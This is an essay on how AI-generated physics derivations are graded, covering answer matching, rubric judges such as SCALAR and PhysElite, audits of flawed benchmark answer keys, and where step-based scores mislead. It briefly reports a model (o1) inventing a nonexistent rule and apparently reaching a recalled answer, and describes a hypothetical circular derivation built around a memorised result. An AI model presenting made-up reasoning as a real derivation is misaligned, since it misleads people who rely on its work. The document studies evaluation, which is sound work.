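# Grading AI-generated physics derivations without a reference answer

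## Grading a physics derivation when the answer is known

A derivation in theoretical physics is a series of steps from stated physical assumptions to a result. The assumptions might be a list of particles and the forces between them, and the result a formula for the lifetime of one of those particles. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write derivations, and someone has to decide whether they are right. This is fairly easy for a textbook exercise, because whoever wrote it has already worked out the result, but nobody has done that for an open research problem.

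Even when the answer is known, a physics derivation is harder to grade than a mathematical proof. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a set of 57 test problems, describes how they differ. A proof establishes an exact statement within a rigid logical framework, while a physics derivation usually reaches a narrower, approximate statement and omits details that specialists expect someone could fill in if necessary. Physicists also often leave the error of an approximation unstated and use the next term in the series as a rough guide to it. A grader therefore has to distinguish accepted shortcuts from real gaps, and the written text alone may not be enough to do so.

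### Two textbook problems

This section uses two exercises from Peskin and Schroeder's *An Introduction to Quantum Field Theory*, a standard graduate textbook, as examples. Quantum field theory treats particles as ripples in fields that fill space. Both exercises use natural units, in which the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. Mass, energy and momentum then have the same unit, and length and time have its inverse. If masses are in GeV (a proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV), a length of 1 GeV⁻¹ is about 0.2 femtometres and a time of 1 GeV⁻¹ is about 6.6 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds.

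**Example A, the propagator.** Take a free field, one whose particles have mass m and do not interact. The field fluctuates even in empty space, and its fluctuations at two separate points are partly in step. The quantity D measures how strongly. The two points lie at spacelike distance r, which means that light could not get from one to the other in the time between them. Moss (2012), in *QFT lecture 4*, reads D as the amplitude for a particle created at one point to propagate to the other, and notes that it decays outside the reach of light but does not vanish. The starting point is a sum over all momenta p:

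D = ∫ d³p/(2π)³ · exp(ip·x)/(2E), with E = √(p² + m²)

and the correct result is

D = m K₁(mr)/(4π²r).

K₁ is a modified Bessel function, a tabulated function that falls off roughly exponentially when its argument is large. At m = r = 1, it equals 0.6019, so D = 0.01525.

Integrating over the directions of p leaves 1/(4π²r) times the integral of p sin(pr)/E over the size of p. That integral is minus the derivative with respect to r of the integral of cos(pr)/E. This second integral is the Bessel function K₀(mr), and differentiating it produces K₁ and the factor m. A mathematician would object to the middle step, because the oscillations of p sin(pr)/E do not die out as p grows, so its integral does not converge in the ordinary sense. Physicists know how to repair this but seldom write the repair down.

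**Example B, the decay rate.** A heavy particle Φ of mass M breaks up into two identical light particles φ, each of mass m. The interaction term in the theory is μΦφφ, where μ sets the strength. By the definition in the lecture notes *Weak decays*, the decay rate Γ is the number of decays per unit time divided by the number of particles present, and the lifetime is 1/Γ. To lowest order in μ,

Γ = (μ²/8πM) · √(1 − 4m²/M²).

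With μ = 1, M = 10 and m = 3, the square root is 0.8, so Γ = 1/(100π), or about 0.00318, and the lifetime is about 314. If the inputs are in GeV, that lifetime is about 2 × 10⁻²² seconds.

The calculation needs little algebra, but there are two places to make a mistake. Because the two φ particles are identical, the decay amplitude has magnitude 2μ, which squares to 4μ², and a sum over all directions counts each outcome twice, so it must be halved. The University of Texas' *PHY–396 K. Solutions for problem set #9* work through the same decay with the interaction written as (μ/2)Φφφ, and get μ²/(32πM) in front of the square root. Replacing μ with 2μ makes the two formulas agree. Each is correct for its own problem statement, but a grader who took the question from one source and the answer key from the other would be off by a factor of four.

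### Matching the final answer

Answer matching is the grading method that takes the least effort. The grader passes a derivation if its final result is equivalent to the reference answer, also called the answer key, and ignores the intermediate steps.

Checking equivalence takes some care because the same answer can be written in different ways. In example B, μ²√(M² − 4m²)/(8πM²) is the answer above, rearranged. Chung and colleagues tried using language models for this comparison and found them very prone to error, so they had every model deliver its result as a short computer program. Their software runs that program and the expert's on the same inputs and compares the numbers. The method handles special functions such as K₁. It does not extend easily to results that are tensor equations or curved spacetimes, where the same physics can take infinitely many algebraic forms, so Chung and colleagues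 left such problems out of their test.

A more basic weakness of answer matching is that wrong reasoning can end at the right formula. Two mistakes may cancel, as when a derivation of example B forgets the halving and also drops a factor of two elsewhere. A model may also reach the answer without deriving it. Chung and colleagues describe a solution by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which one expression contained a product equal to zero. The model wrote that the two factors had to stay apart so that the expression would not vanish, but no such rule exists. The final answer was still correct, and Chung and colleagues concluded that the model had guessed or recalled it.

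### Judges and rubrics

Somebody has to read the steps to catch such cases. The judge is the person or language model that assigns the score by applying a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. A process criterion is a standard for the reasoning rather than the final answer.

*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, reports both an answer score and a process score. For the process score, a language model splits the derivation into its key steps and gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0. It judges the derivation by its own route instead of matching it to the reference solution, because a physics problem often has several valid solutions. Three language models judge each response, and their scores are averaged. All 18 models tested scored higher on steps than on answers. Grok-4.2 had the highest answer score, 33.7% against 28.1%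 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude had the highest process score, 49.6 against 47.6 for Grok.

A derivation can receive a high process score and still reach a wrong result, because the steps before the first mistake get points. This is reasonable for grading a student but less useful to someone who wants to build on the formula.

Grading steps also raises cases that never arise in answer matching. In *Quantum Fields*, Kachelrieß gives a worked solution of example A in which one exponent appears as −m(m+y)r instead of −(m+y)r. The extra m is clearly a misprint, because it is gone by the end of the calculation and the result is correct. A strict judge of steps would mark it as an error, but most physicists would simply correct it and keep reading.

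### Two ways to be wrong

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong derivation and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. The o1 solution is a false acceptance by answer matching. False rejections often have causes unrelated to physics. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) describes an olympiad student whose working was correct but who miscopied the final answer into the answer box. A program that compared only the box would have failed the solution, but the study's AI grader read the full working and gave credit.

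In the TPBench study, GPT-4o, by then a mid-range OpenAI model, graded 2,850 solutions from A to D with the expert's solution in view, and a numerical comparison also checked each answer. If an A counts as a pass and the numerical comparison is always right, nearly a fifth of the passes went to solutions with wrong answers, but only about a tenth of all the wrong solutions passed. (These figures are rounded because the totals printed in the paper do not quite add up.) Only the second figure measures how often the grader accepts a wrong solution. The first also depends on how many of the submitted solutions were wrong, so it would rise on a harder set of problems even if the grader's error rates stayed the same.

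The two errors also have different consequences. Rejecting a correct derivation wastes it, or at least the time of whoever has to look at it again. But a wrong derivation that is accepted can end up in a paper, and other people may rely on it in their own calculations.

### A full grading scheme: SCALAR

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) combines answer matching with a rubric. Its system, SCALAR, uses three language models. The Actor, in the role of a student, attempts a problem. The Critic, in the role of a teaching assistant, comments on the attempt, and the Actor tries again, for at most four or five rounds. The Judge, in the role of an examiner, scores each attempt. Examples A and B are two of the study's three problems, and the third comes from string theory.

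The Judge distributes 100 points:

| Criterion | Points | What the Judge looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50 | errors in the steps, and the final result |
| Mathematical rigour | 10 | whether the statements have a justification |
| Logical flow | 10 | whether each step follows from earlier ones |
| Quality of justification | 10 | how fully the text explains its results |
| Completeness | 10 | whether it covers everything in the task |
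| Physical consistency | 10 | units, limiting cases, plausibility |

An attempt passes if its final answer is equivalent to the reference, its total score is at least 80, and its correctness score is at least 40. Answers can be equivalent despite rearranged algebra or different notation, but not if they differ in sign, numerical factor or functional form, or if a term is missing. An attempt without a final formula fails.

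Whether an attempt passes depends mostly on whether its final answer matches the reference. A derivation of example B that is flawless except for a factor of two at the end could score well over 90 points and still fail. The other two conditions screen out right answers with poor support. Even with all 50 points for correctness, an attempt needs 30 of the 50 process points to reach 80. But these two conditions are not very strict. A correctness score of 40 is near the top of a band that the rubric describes as having "substantial gaps", with errors in at least one step out of ten, and an attempt with that score can pass if its final answer is right.

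With a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the Actor, 90.7% of 300 runs on example B passed, compared with 64.7% of 300 runs on example A. Niarchos and colleagues warn that these published exercises, or their solutions, may have been in the models' training data. They reviewed unusual and ambiguous verdicts by hand and had other models rescore the same dialogues, but those models did not always agree.

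Both the Judge and the Critic had access to the reference solution. The Critic was instructed not to disclose it, but could still use it to steer the Actor toward the correct answer. Niarchos and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the set-up to supervised tutoring.

### The proposal for problems without a reference

An appendix to the same paper briefly discusses grading without a reference solution. It says the five process criteria would "remain meaningful", but correctness and the pass rule would have to change because both depend on comparison with the key. Outside validation would have to replace that comparison, and the paper's candidates include symbolic checks, limiting cases, simulations, experiments, theorem prover output and expert review. The correctness score would then record how many of these constraints a derivation satisfies. Elsewhere in the paper, Niarchos and colleagues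 sketch a division of labour in which the researcher takes over the Critic's role, supplying consistency checks and intuition, and an external arbiter such as a measurement or a theorem prover replaces the Judge.

They propose this but do not test it. Every score in the study, including those for rigour and logical flow, came from a Judge that had the correct solution. That makes the five process scores hard to interpret on their own. A judge who can see that the final factor is wrong may examine the step that produced it more closely and mark down its justification, but might find that step convincing without the solution. The study's data cannot separate the effect of seeing the solution from the quality of the reasoning. A direct test would give the same derivations to the same judge twice, once with the reference solution and once without, and count how many wrong derivations still score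 well without it.

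## Checking the question and the answer key first

SCALAR's pass rule assumes that each problem has one answer and that the reference solution contains it. This assumption is fairly safe for standard textbook exercises, but much less so for the harder problem sets that people now use to test AI. In 2026, physicists rechecked 250 questions on which graders had marked a leading model wrong, and attributed only 12 of the failures to the model. In the other cases, the question was defective, the answer key was wrong, or the grader had not recognised a correct answer.

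A grader should check the question and the answer key before reading the derivation. The question needs checking even when there is no key, because two correct derivations that use different conventions can appear to contradict each other.

### Does the question fix one answer?

A problem is well posed if its statement, together with its conventions, fixes one answer. To test this, a grader can write down the conventions for signs, normalisation and units, the assumptions that the answer depends on, the allowed range of each parameter, and the exact quantity to find. For examples A and B the list is short:

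| | Example A, the propagator | Example B, the decay rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | natural units; a spacelike interval squares to −r² (in some books, +r²) | natural units; the interaction is μΦφφ, not (μ/2)Φφφ |
| Assumptions | free field, empty space | Φ at rest, lowest order in μ |
| Allowed range | spacelike distance, r > 0 | M > 2m |
| Quantity to find | D, in terms of Bessel functions | the lifetime 1/Γ |

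A convention matters only if another choice would change the answer. Peskin and Schroeder put a minus sign in front of μΦφφ, for example, but the rate depends on μ², so the sign doesn't affect it. A factor of ½ in front of μ does change the rate, which is why the two published formulas for this decay differ.

A quantity's name can also leave its convention unclear. Niarchos and colleagues call the quantity in example A the Feynman propagator, which some textbooks define with an extra factor of i. Their Judge was told to treat a difference in complex phase as a different answer, so if the problem had given only the name, the Judge would have failed a solution that used the other definition. Their problem statement avoids this by defining D as the average of a product of two fields in empty space.

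The last two rows are easy to skip. If M = 10 and m = 6, the formula for Γ contains the square root of a negative number, and the true rate is zero because Φ is too light to produce two φ particles. Peskin and Schroeder ask for the lifetime, so a derivation that stops at Γ is incomplete. With the earlier numbers (μ = 1, M = 10, m = 3), the lifetime is 314, but a careless solver might report the half-life, 218, instead.

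Experts leave gaps like these in their own questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one from CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. The question is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which spins (tiny magnets) sit on a honeycomb lattice and interact with their nearest neighbours. The question's author set all the coupling strengths to 1 but never wrote out the formula for the energy. Solvers had to count the ground states (the states of lowest energy), count how many of them belong to a particular class, and give the ground-state energy to three decimal places.

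Some physicists write each interaction as a product of two Pauli matrices, whose possible values are +1 and −1. Others use spin operators, which are half as large. An interaction that contributes 1 in the first convention contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ in the second, so the lattice's total energy differs by a factor of four. A grader whose answer key uses one convention would fail a correct calculation in the other. The number of ground states is the same in both, because dividing every energy by four does not change which states are lowest. The expert reviewer fixed the question by adding the formula, written with Pauli matrices.

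The same list helps with reading the derivation. After repairing or removing the faulty questions, Ansari and colleagues looked at the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, kept getting wrong. In one, the model had to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams. It found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals and got 35/384 instead of 192. In another, it accepted a claim that a system was superconducting. The claim fails if electrons cannot hop between sites, and the question explicitly allowed that case.

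### The Yale audit

These examples come from an audit led by researchers at Yale University, with colleagues at the trading firm Jump Trading and two other universities. It covered six benchmarks, or standard test sets. Three consist largely of existing exercises: UGPhysics (undergraduate level), PHYBench (up to olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (more advanced). Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and other many-particle systems) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam). The audit included only text questions with a definite final answer.

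For HLE-Physics and the three sets of existing exercises, Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions and kept the 250 on which the original grader had rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students reviewed these and could consult a preliminary AI review. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers, covering all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt. They were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so for those challenges they had to work out their own.

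Each case received one of three labels:

- **Model error:** the question is well posed and the key is right, but the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and key are fine and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejected it.
- **Benchmark error:** the question or the key is defective.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before | Score after |
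|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| **Total (308)** | **194** | **95** | **19** | | |

The total of 19 probably understates the model's mistakes, because reviewers labelled a defective question a benchmark error even if the model had also gone wrong. The total also mixes two kinds of count, since the benchmark errors for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark are defective questions rather than rejected answers. Grader errors are unknown for those two because the original verdicts on individual questions were not available.

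The labels involve some judgement. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected questions and disagreed on the labels for 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of these disagreements, one student chose benchmark error and the other chose grader error, so neither blamed the model.

Nobody reviewed the 252 questions on which the original graders had accepted an answer, so the audit measures false rejections but not false acceptances. It would miss a wrong key if the model had made the same mistake or memorised the key.

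### Wrong keys and failed matches

Some of the faulty keys contained simple mistakes. In one HLE-Physics question, an observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer, where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4.

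The key was −√2, which cannot be right because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The correct value follows from the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)], which is the same for all observers under relativity. This ratio equals 1 for the first observer because all the angles are equal, so the correct answer for the second observer is (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The grader had marked GPT-5.6-Sol wrong for giving this answer.

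Other keys gave answers to questions that could not be answered from the information provided. One PRISM-Physics question offered three possible flight times for an electron but gave no distance or speed. The key was 33 nanoseconds. The model replied that the information was insufficient, and the grader marked that reply wrong.

Grader errors were most common in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which compare formulas by fixed rules. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and each ball has weight P. The model's answer for the tension in the rope was P/(3√6), the key was √6P/18, and the software gave the model no credit. The two answers are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18.

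A short force balance confirms the value. The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball presses on each lower ball with a force P/√6, and the horizontal part of that force is P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inward with a force √3T, where T is its tension. Setting √3T equal to P/(3√2) gives T = P/(3√6).

This calculation assumes that the rope was not already tight before the fourth ball arrived and that the balls do not grip one another. The problem states neither assumption, but most physicists would make both. Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as an error only if the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously. The formula missing from the Kitaev question counts as an error under this rule, since both conventions are common.

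Two formulas may also match only within the range a question covers. One HLE-Physics question asked about the force between the ends of a polymer chain when they are close together. The model gave a general formula, with an exponential factor that approaches 1 at small separations, and its simpler small-separation form. It used a minus sign to indicate attraction, while the key gave the simple form without the sign. The grader rejected the model's answer even though the two agree at small separations.

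### How much the corrected scores show

The rise in scores is hard to interpret because the two scores cover different questions. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 defective questions from HLE-Physics and kept 116. The model had failed all 86 in the run that selected cases for review, so removing them would have raised its score even with no other change. If it had also scored zero on them in the first evaluation, its original 47.3% would become about 82% on the remaining 116, which is higher than the 78.7% it got. Removing unfair questions is reasonable, but the new score mostly covers questions that the grader had already marked correct.

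CMT-Benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because the grading method stayed the same and the experts repaired 29 of its 30 defective questions, dropping only one. The model's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The experts reviewed every question, so the share they found defective, 60%, is also a proper estimate of the benchmark's defect rate. By the same reasoning, the rate was 38% for the part of CritPt they reviewed.

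According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each CritPt challenge received more than 40 hours of expert review on average, which makes the benchmark's figure surprising. But defective questions explain only a small part of the change in GPT-5.6-Sol's score. With the original wording and the reviewers' own solutions as the key, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges, and the repairs added about five points. The 14 unaudited challenges cannot account for the rest, because even if the model had failed all of them, its official score on the other 56 would be only about 40%. The remaining possible causes are the official key, the official grading software, and differences in how the two tests ran the model, but outsiders cannot tell which without access to the official solutions.

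The reviewers' new keys could also contain errors. Each CritPt and CMT-Benchmark problem had one reviewer, who could use AI tools but had to verify the result independently. If the reviewer missed a model's mistake, it would have entered the key, and a model that repeated it would have been marked correct. Ansari and colleagues cite a separate audit by Anthropic, which obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. The agreement between the audits is encouraging, although the model, questions and judge were different.

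### Fresh problems, fresh errors

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems. They asked specialists for problems related to current research whose solutions were easy to verify, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used results from their notes that they had never published. More often, contributors changed something in a problem from one of their recent papers and calculated the new answer. One of these modified problems moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took an author of the original paper about a day.

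The grading used only numbers, to avoid mismatches like the one over the rope. If the natural answer to a question was a formula, the team added values for the quantities in it. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The final question specified the strength of the interaction, the properties of the material, and the mass and speed of the axions.

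Numbers do not help with unclear conventions, however. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the team changed the answer key to allow for the agents' choices.

The answer keys were also unreliable. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of the problems. When Chandra and colleagues showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The team went back to the contributors, who found subtle errors in their work, and in every such case Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that one of the faulty solutions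 was his.

If corrected keys account for the whole rise, four or five of the 50 keys were wrong, even though specialists had prepared them for this purpose. The one remaining miss may not be a physics error. The task was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that their solution plays somewhat on the terms in the prompt. No other agent solved the task either.

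As in the Yale audit, people looked again because the model appeared to have failed. If Astra had made the same mistake as a contributor, its answer would have passed as correct. This could have happened, because some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions.

### When the derivation and the key disagree

How often a solver is right when it disagrees with the key depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose that 90% of the keys in a set are right, that the solver is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated and never lead to the same wrong answer. In 1,000 problems, the solver will be wrong and the key right 45 times, the solver right and the key wrong 95 times, and both wrong 5 times. The solver is right in about two thirds of these disagreements. If it were right on only half the problems, that share would fall to 9%. A set of keys that was accurate enough for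 grading weak models can therefore be unreliable for identifying the mistakes of strong ones.

Agreement between a solver's answer and the key is better evidence, as long as the solver and the key's author did not copy the same error. In one HLE-Physics question, three of GPT-5.6-Sol's four attempts took an extra minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. If the key's author had also relied on that paper, the key would have matched those wrong answers.

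A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate and should not decide the grade by itself. Some disagreements can be found before grading starts. Before releasing *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 problems built from theoretical physics papers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used blind solving to test whether each problem's statement, solution and scoring criteria agree.

It helps to start by evaluating both results at several sets of inputs. If they agree everywhere, they differ only in how they are written. If their ratio is always the same simple number, such as −1, 2 or 4, a convention may be responsible, and the grader should go back to the list made at the start. The factor of four between the published formulas for example B is one such case. But a solver who forgets to halve the sum over directions is also off by a constant factor of two, so a constant ratio does not show that the derivation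 is correct. A ratio that changes with the inputs more often means one result is wrong.

The grader should next find the first line where the derivation conflicts with the reference solution and rework that line, preferably without looking at either version. A judge that defers to the reference can't help, because the reference is in doubt. If reworking the line doesn't settle the disagreement, the grader should treat the problem as having no reference answer.

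## Scoring the reasoning: which criteria still work

When the reference answer is missing or untrusted, the grader still has the derivation. Niarchos and colleagues expect five of SCALAR's six criteria to keep their meaning in that case. They give a formula or a scale for every criterion, so we can test this claim on a derivation with a known mistake.

### SCALAR's formulas

| Criterion (points) | What the judge measures | Full marks | Next band down |
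|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (50) | errors ÷ steps, the error density | no errors, and a result within 1% of the expected one | below 0.1: 42 to 49 |
| Mathematical rigour (10) | justified statements ÷ all statements | 1 | at least 0.8: 7 to 9 |
| Logical flow (10) | whether each step follows from earlier ones | no circular or disconnected steps | minor gaps in organisation: 7 to 9 |
| Quality of justification (10) | average number of explanation steps per result | 3 or more | between 2 and 3: 7 to 9 |
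| Completeness (10) | requirements addressed ÷ all requirements | 1 | at least 0.8: 7 to 9 |
| Physical consistency (10) | units, limiting cases, plausibility | all correct | minor issues: 7 to 9 |

The cut-offs are conventions. Niarchos and colleagues chose them to make the grading reproducible, and suggest that larger studies examine how the choice affects the results.

The following derivation of the lifetime in example B has 12 steps and one mistake:

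1. The interaction μΦφφ turns one Φ particle into two φ particles.
2. Either φ field can create either particle, so the amplitude has magnitude 2μ.
3. Its square is 4μ².
4. The decay rate is 1/(2M) times the squared amplitude, summed over all outcomes.
5. Φ is at rest, so the two φ particles leave with equal and opposite momenta of size p.
6. They share the energy equally, so each has M/2.
7. Since (M/2)² = p² + m², p = (M/2)√(1 − 4m²/M²).
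8. The squared amplitude is the same in every direction, so it factors out of the sum.
9. The direction of one particle fixes the direction of the other, so a sum over all directions counts every outcome once.
10. That sum is p/(4πM), which equals √(1 − 4m²/M²)/(8π).
11. Multiplying the factors gives Γ = (μ²/4πM)√(1 − 4m²/M²).
12. The lifetime is 1/Γ.

The mistake is in step 9, which leaves out the factor of 1/2 for identical particles. With μ = 1, M = 10 and m = 3, the lifetime comes out as 157 instead of 314.

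### What the answer key contributed

A judge who has the key and finds the mistake would count one error in 12 steps, an error density of 0.083, which earns 42 to 49 points for correctness. The derivation could also get all 50 process points, because its statements come with reasons, its steps are in order, and it ends with the lifetime, as the question required. The units are right, and the rate falls to zero when μ = 0 or M = 2m, as it should. The total could reach 99, and the derivation fails only because its final formula does not match the reference.

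Without the answer key, the judge can't apply that test and loses the clue that something is wrong. A judge who believes step 9 would find no errors.

The pass mark of 80 is also unreachable, because the five process criteria add up to only 50 points. Lowering it in proportion, to 40, would not help, because the flawed derivation could still score 50.

### Completeness and physical consistency

A judge can score these two criteria without an answer key, with little change from how Niarchos and colleagues wrote them. To score completeness, the judge needs only the question. The judge should list the requirements before reading the derivation, and can start from the conventions, assumptions and quantities listed when the question was checked. For example B, a derivation that stops at Γ is incomplete because it never gives the lifetime, and the judge can see this without knowing the correct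 value.

A judge needs to know some physics to check physical consistency, but doesn't need the reference answer. Xu and colleagues describe a failed attempt at a PhysElite olympiad problem that shows how much a judge can find this way. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to analyse a gas that expands from volume V₀/2 to V₀ along a straight line on a pressure-volume graph, then returns to its starting point at constant temperature. The problem asked for five things, including the heat capacity along the line. The response gave no formula for the heat capacity, so it addressed four of the five requirements and would earn 7 to 9 points for completeness.

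Two of the model's other results are impossible. It claimed that the gas switches from absorbing heat to releasing it at a volume of 9V₀/8, which is outside the path. It also calculated that the heat absorbed along the line is three times the work the gas does. The two ends of the line have the same temperature, so an ideal gas has the same internal energy at both, and the heat must equal the work. Both errors come from the model writing 27/4 for a coefficient that should have been 21/4. A judge could notice that these results are impossible without knowing the correct coefficient.

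However, the flawed derivation in example B passes both tests. A derivation scores well on completeness if it answers every part of the question, even if the answers are wrong. Physical consistency rules out more, but it misses a factor-of-two error because the factor has no units and doubling the rate does not change where it falls to zero. A low score on either criterion is a good reason to send a derivation back, but a high score shows only that the derivation has avoided some visible mistakes.

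### Rigour and error density

These two criteria depend on the judge's ability to tell valid reasons from invalid ones. The rigour formula counts justified statements, but a judge could take "justified" to mean either that a statement comes with a reason or that the reason is valid. If any reason will do, step 9 counts as justified, and so does the rule that o1 invented to keep a product from vanishing. If the reason has to be valid, the judge must check the physics of every statement, which is most of the work of checking the derivation.

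Invalid reasons can sound convincing. Another PhysElite problem is to prove that the peak of a black body's spectrum, plotted against wavelength, grows as the fifth power of temperature. Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the peak must grow as the fourth power, because the total energy does and the whole curve rises with it. But the curve also narrows as the temperature rises, so its peak has to grow faster than its area. The question had already given the correct power. If it had asked the solver to find the power, a judge would have needed to notice that the argument ignored the narrowing.

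Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers and found that about two thirds came from errors in the set-up: misreading the situation, applying the wrong physical law or misjudging the geometry. Algebra errors accounted for 18% and arithmetic errors for 6%. When the set-up is wrong, every later step can still follow correctly from the one before, so a judge who checks only those steps would find little to object to.

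Strict judges have the opposite problem. The usual derivation of example A includes a non-convergent integral that physicists seldom justify. If that derivation has five statements and only this one lacks a proper justification, the ratio is 0.8 and the derivation loses at least one point for rigour, although most physicists would accept it. Xu and colleagues report a similar disagreement over the entropy change when two identical balls, one twice as hot as the other, come into contact. The response used the standard formula and got the right answer. GPT-5.2, as the judge, gave one step half credit because the response had not explained the reversible path behind the formula, while a human expert gave that step full credit.

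Another problem with error density is that the score depends on how finely the solver divides the work, so splitting the algebra into more lines raises the score without improving the physics. If the solver had written the 12 steps as 6, the same mistake would give a density of 0.167 and at most 41 points for correctness.

The score also depends on whether a judge counts inherited errors. Steps 10, 11 and 12 contain wrong values because of step 9. Counting all four gives a density of 0.33 and at most 26 points, a range that SCALAR reserves for "fundamental conceptual or methodological errors". The same derivation could therefore score 49 or 26 for correctness, because the formula doesn't specify whether inherited errors count. GPT-5.2 took both approaches as a PhysElite judge. It gave no credit to a step that inherited the wrong coefficient in the gas problem, but gave half credit in another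 problem to a calculation that used a wrong number from the previous step.

For an open problem, a list of specific objections is more useful than either ratio. Someone else can check an objection such as "Step 9 counts each outcome once, but the particles are identical", while an error density of 0.083 doesn't show where the errors are.

### Logical flow and length of explanation

To score logical flow, a judge can draw an arrow from each step to every step that uses it. In a sensible derivation, the arrows form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path along them leads back to where it started. The judge needs only the derivation's text to draw them.

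Circular reasoning is a serious defect. Suppose a model has memorized the answer to example A, writes D = C·K₁(mr)/r, and finds the constant C by comparing this with the published formula. The result is correct, but the derivation assumes what it was supposed to show. A judge can catch this by tracing what each step depends on.

The absence of loops is much weaker evidence. The 12-step derivation has none, and correcting step 9 would not change its graph, so the flawed and corrected versions must receive the same score for flow.

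Automating the criterion does not remove this weakness. *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sentences in a model's reasoning with a list of key steps to measure whether the steps appear, whether they come in the right order, and whether the reasoning moves forward or keeps returning to the same points. It compares them by similarity of meaning, so a sentence that counts every outcome once would probably look very similar to one that counts every outcome twice. The method also needs the list of key steps. For this study, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote problems and solutions based on published papers, then extracted the steps from its own solutions.

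SCALAR's "quality of justification" mostly measures length. A derivation earns full marks if it averages three explanation steps per result. A physicist's two-sentence derivation of example A would lose points for being short, while the flawed derivation could gain points if three true sentences about momentum conservation were added to step 9, even though they fix nothing. In the SCALAR experiments, the models fell short on this criterion more persistently than on any other.

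A grader has good reason to ask for clear order and full explanations, because they help a reader find mistakes. But a language model can produce both for a wrong result, so neither should count towards judging the result correct.

### Marking each step

PhysElite's process score averages the marks for each step (1, 0.5 or 0). Half credit goes to a step with the right idea but a slip, a missing condition or an unfinished calculation. The judges follow the solver's own route, but they are told to evaluate each step against both the question and the reference answer, so the published scores do not show how the method performs without a reference answer.

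One of the optics problems suggests how averaging the step scores might mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the thickness of a transparent film from a graph of how much light passes through it at each frequency. It derived the right formula in three steps, and each earned full credit. It then misread the graph, putting the peaks 10 terahertz apart when the true spacing was about 2.35, and got 0 for that step. The final calculation used the right method with the wrong spacing and got 0.5. The five steps averaged 0.70, although the model's answer was 11.5 micrometres and the film was about 50 micrometres thick.

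A judge without the reference could find this mistake only by going back to the graph and counting the peaks. A judge who read only the derivation could easily give all five steps full marks.

An average also hides whether a derivation contains any errors. Suppose that each step has a 98% chance of being right and that errors are independent. A 20-step derivation then has a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of being free of errors. Raising this to 95% would require each step to be right about 99.7% of the time.

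Errors are often not independent, because a solver who misunderstands the problem may get many steps wrong. The average step score is therefore not enough to determine how many derivations are flawless. A score of 98% means an average of 0.4 wrong steps per 20-step derivation. If no derivation contains more than one wrong step, 60% are flawless. If the wrong steps are all concentrated in a few derivations, as many as 98% could be flawless.

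In PhysElite's results, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average step score, but Grok-4.2 solved more problems in full (21.8%, roughly 1.3 times Claude's share). In up to 7.8% of cases, Claude's only mistake was in the last step, typically a wrong sign, a bad substitution or a faulty simplification. A ten-step derivation with only that mistake would score at least 0.9 despite ending in the wrong formula.

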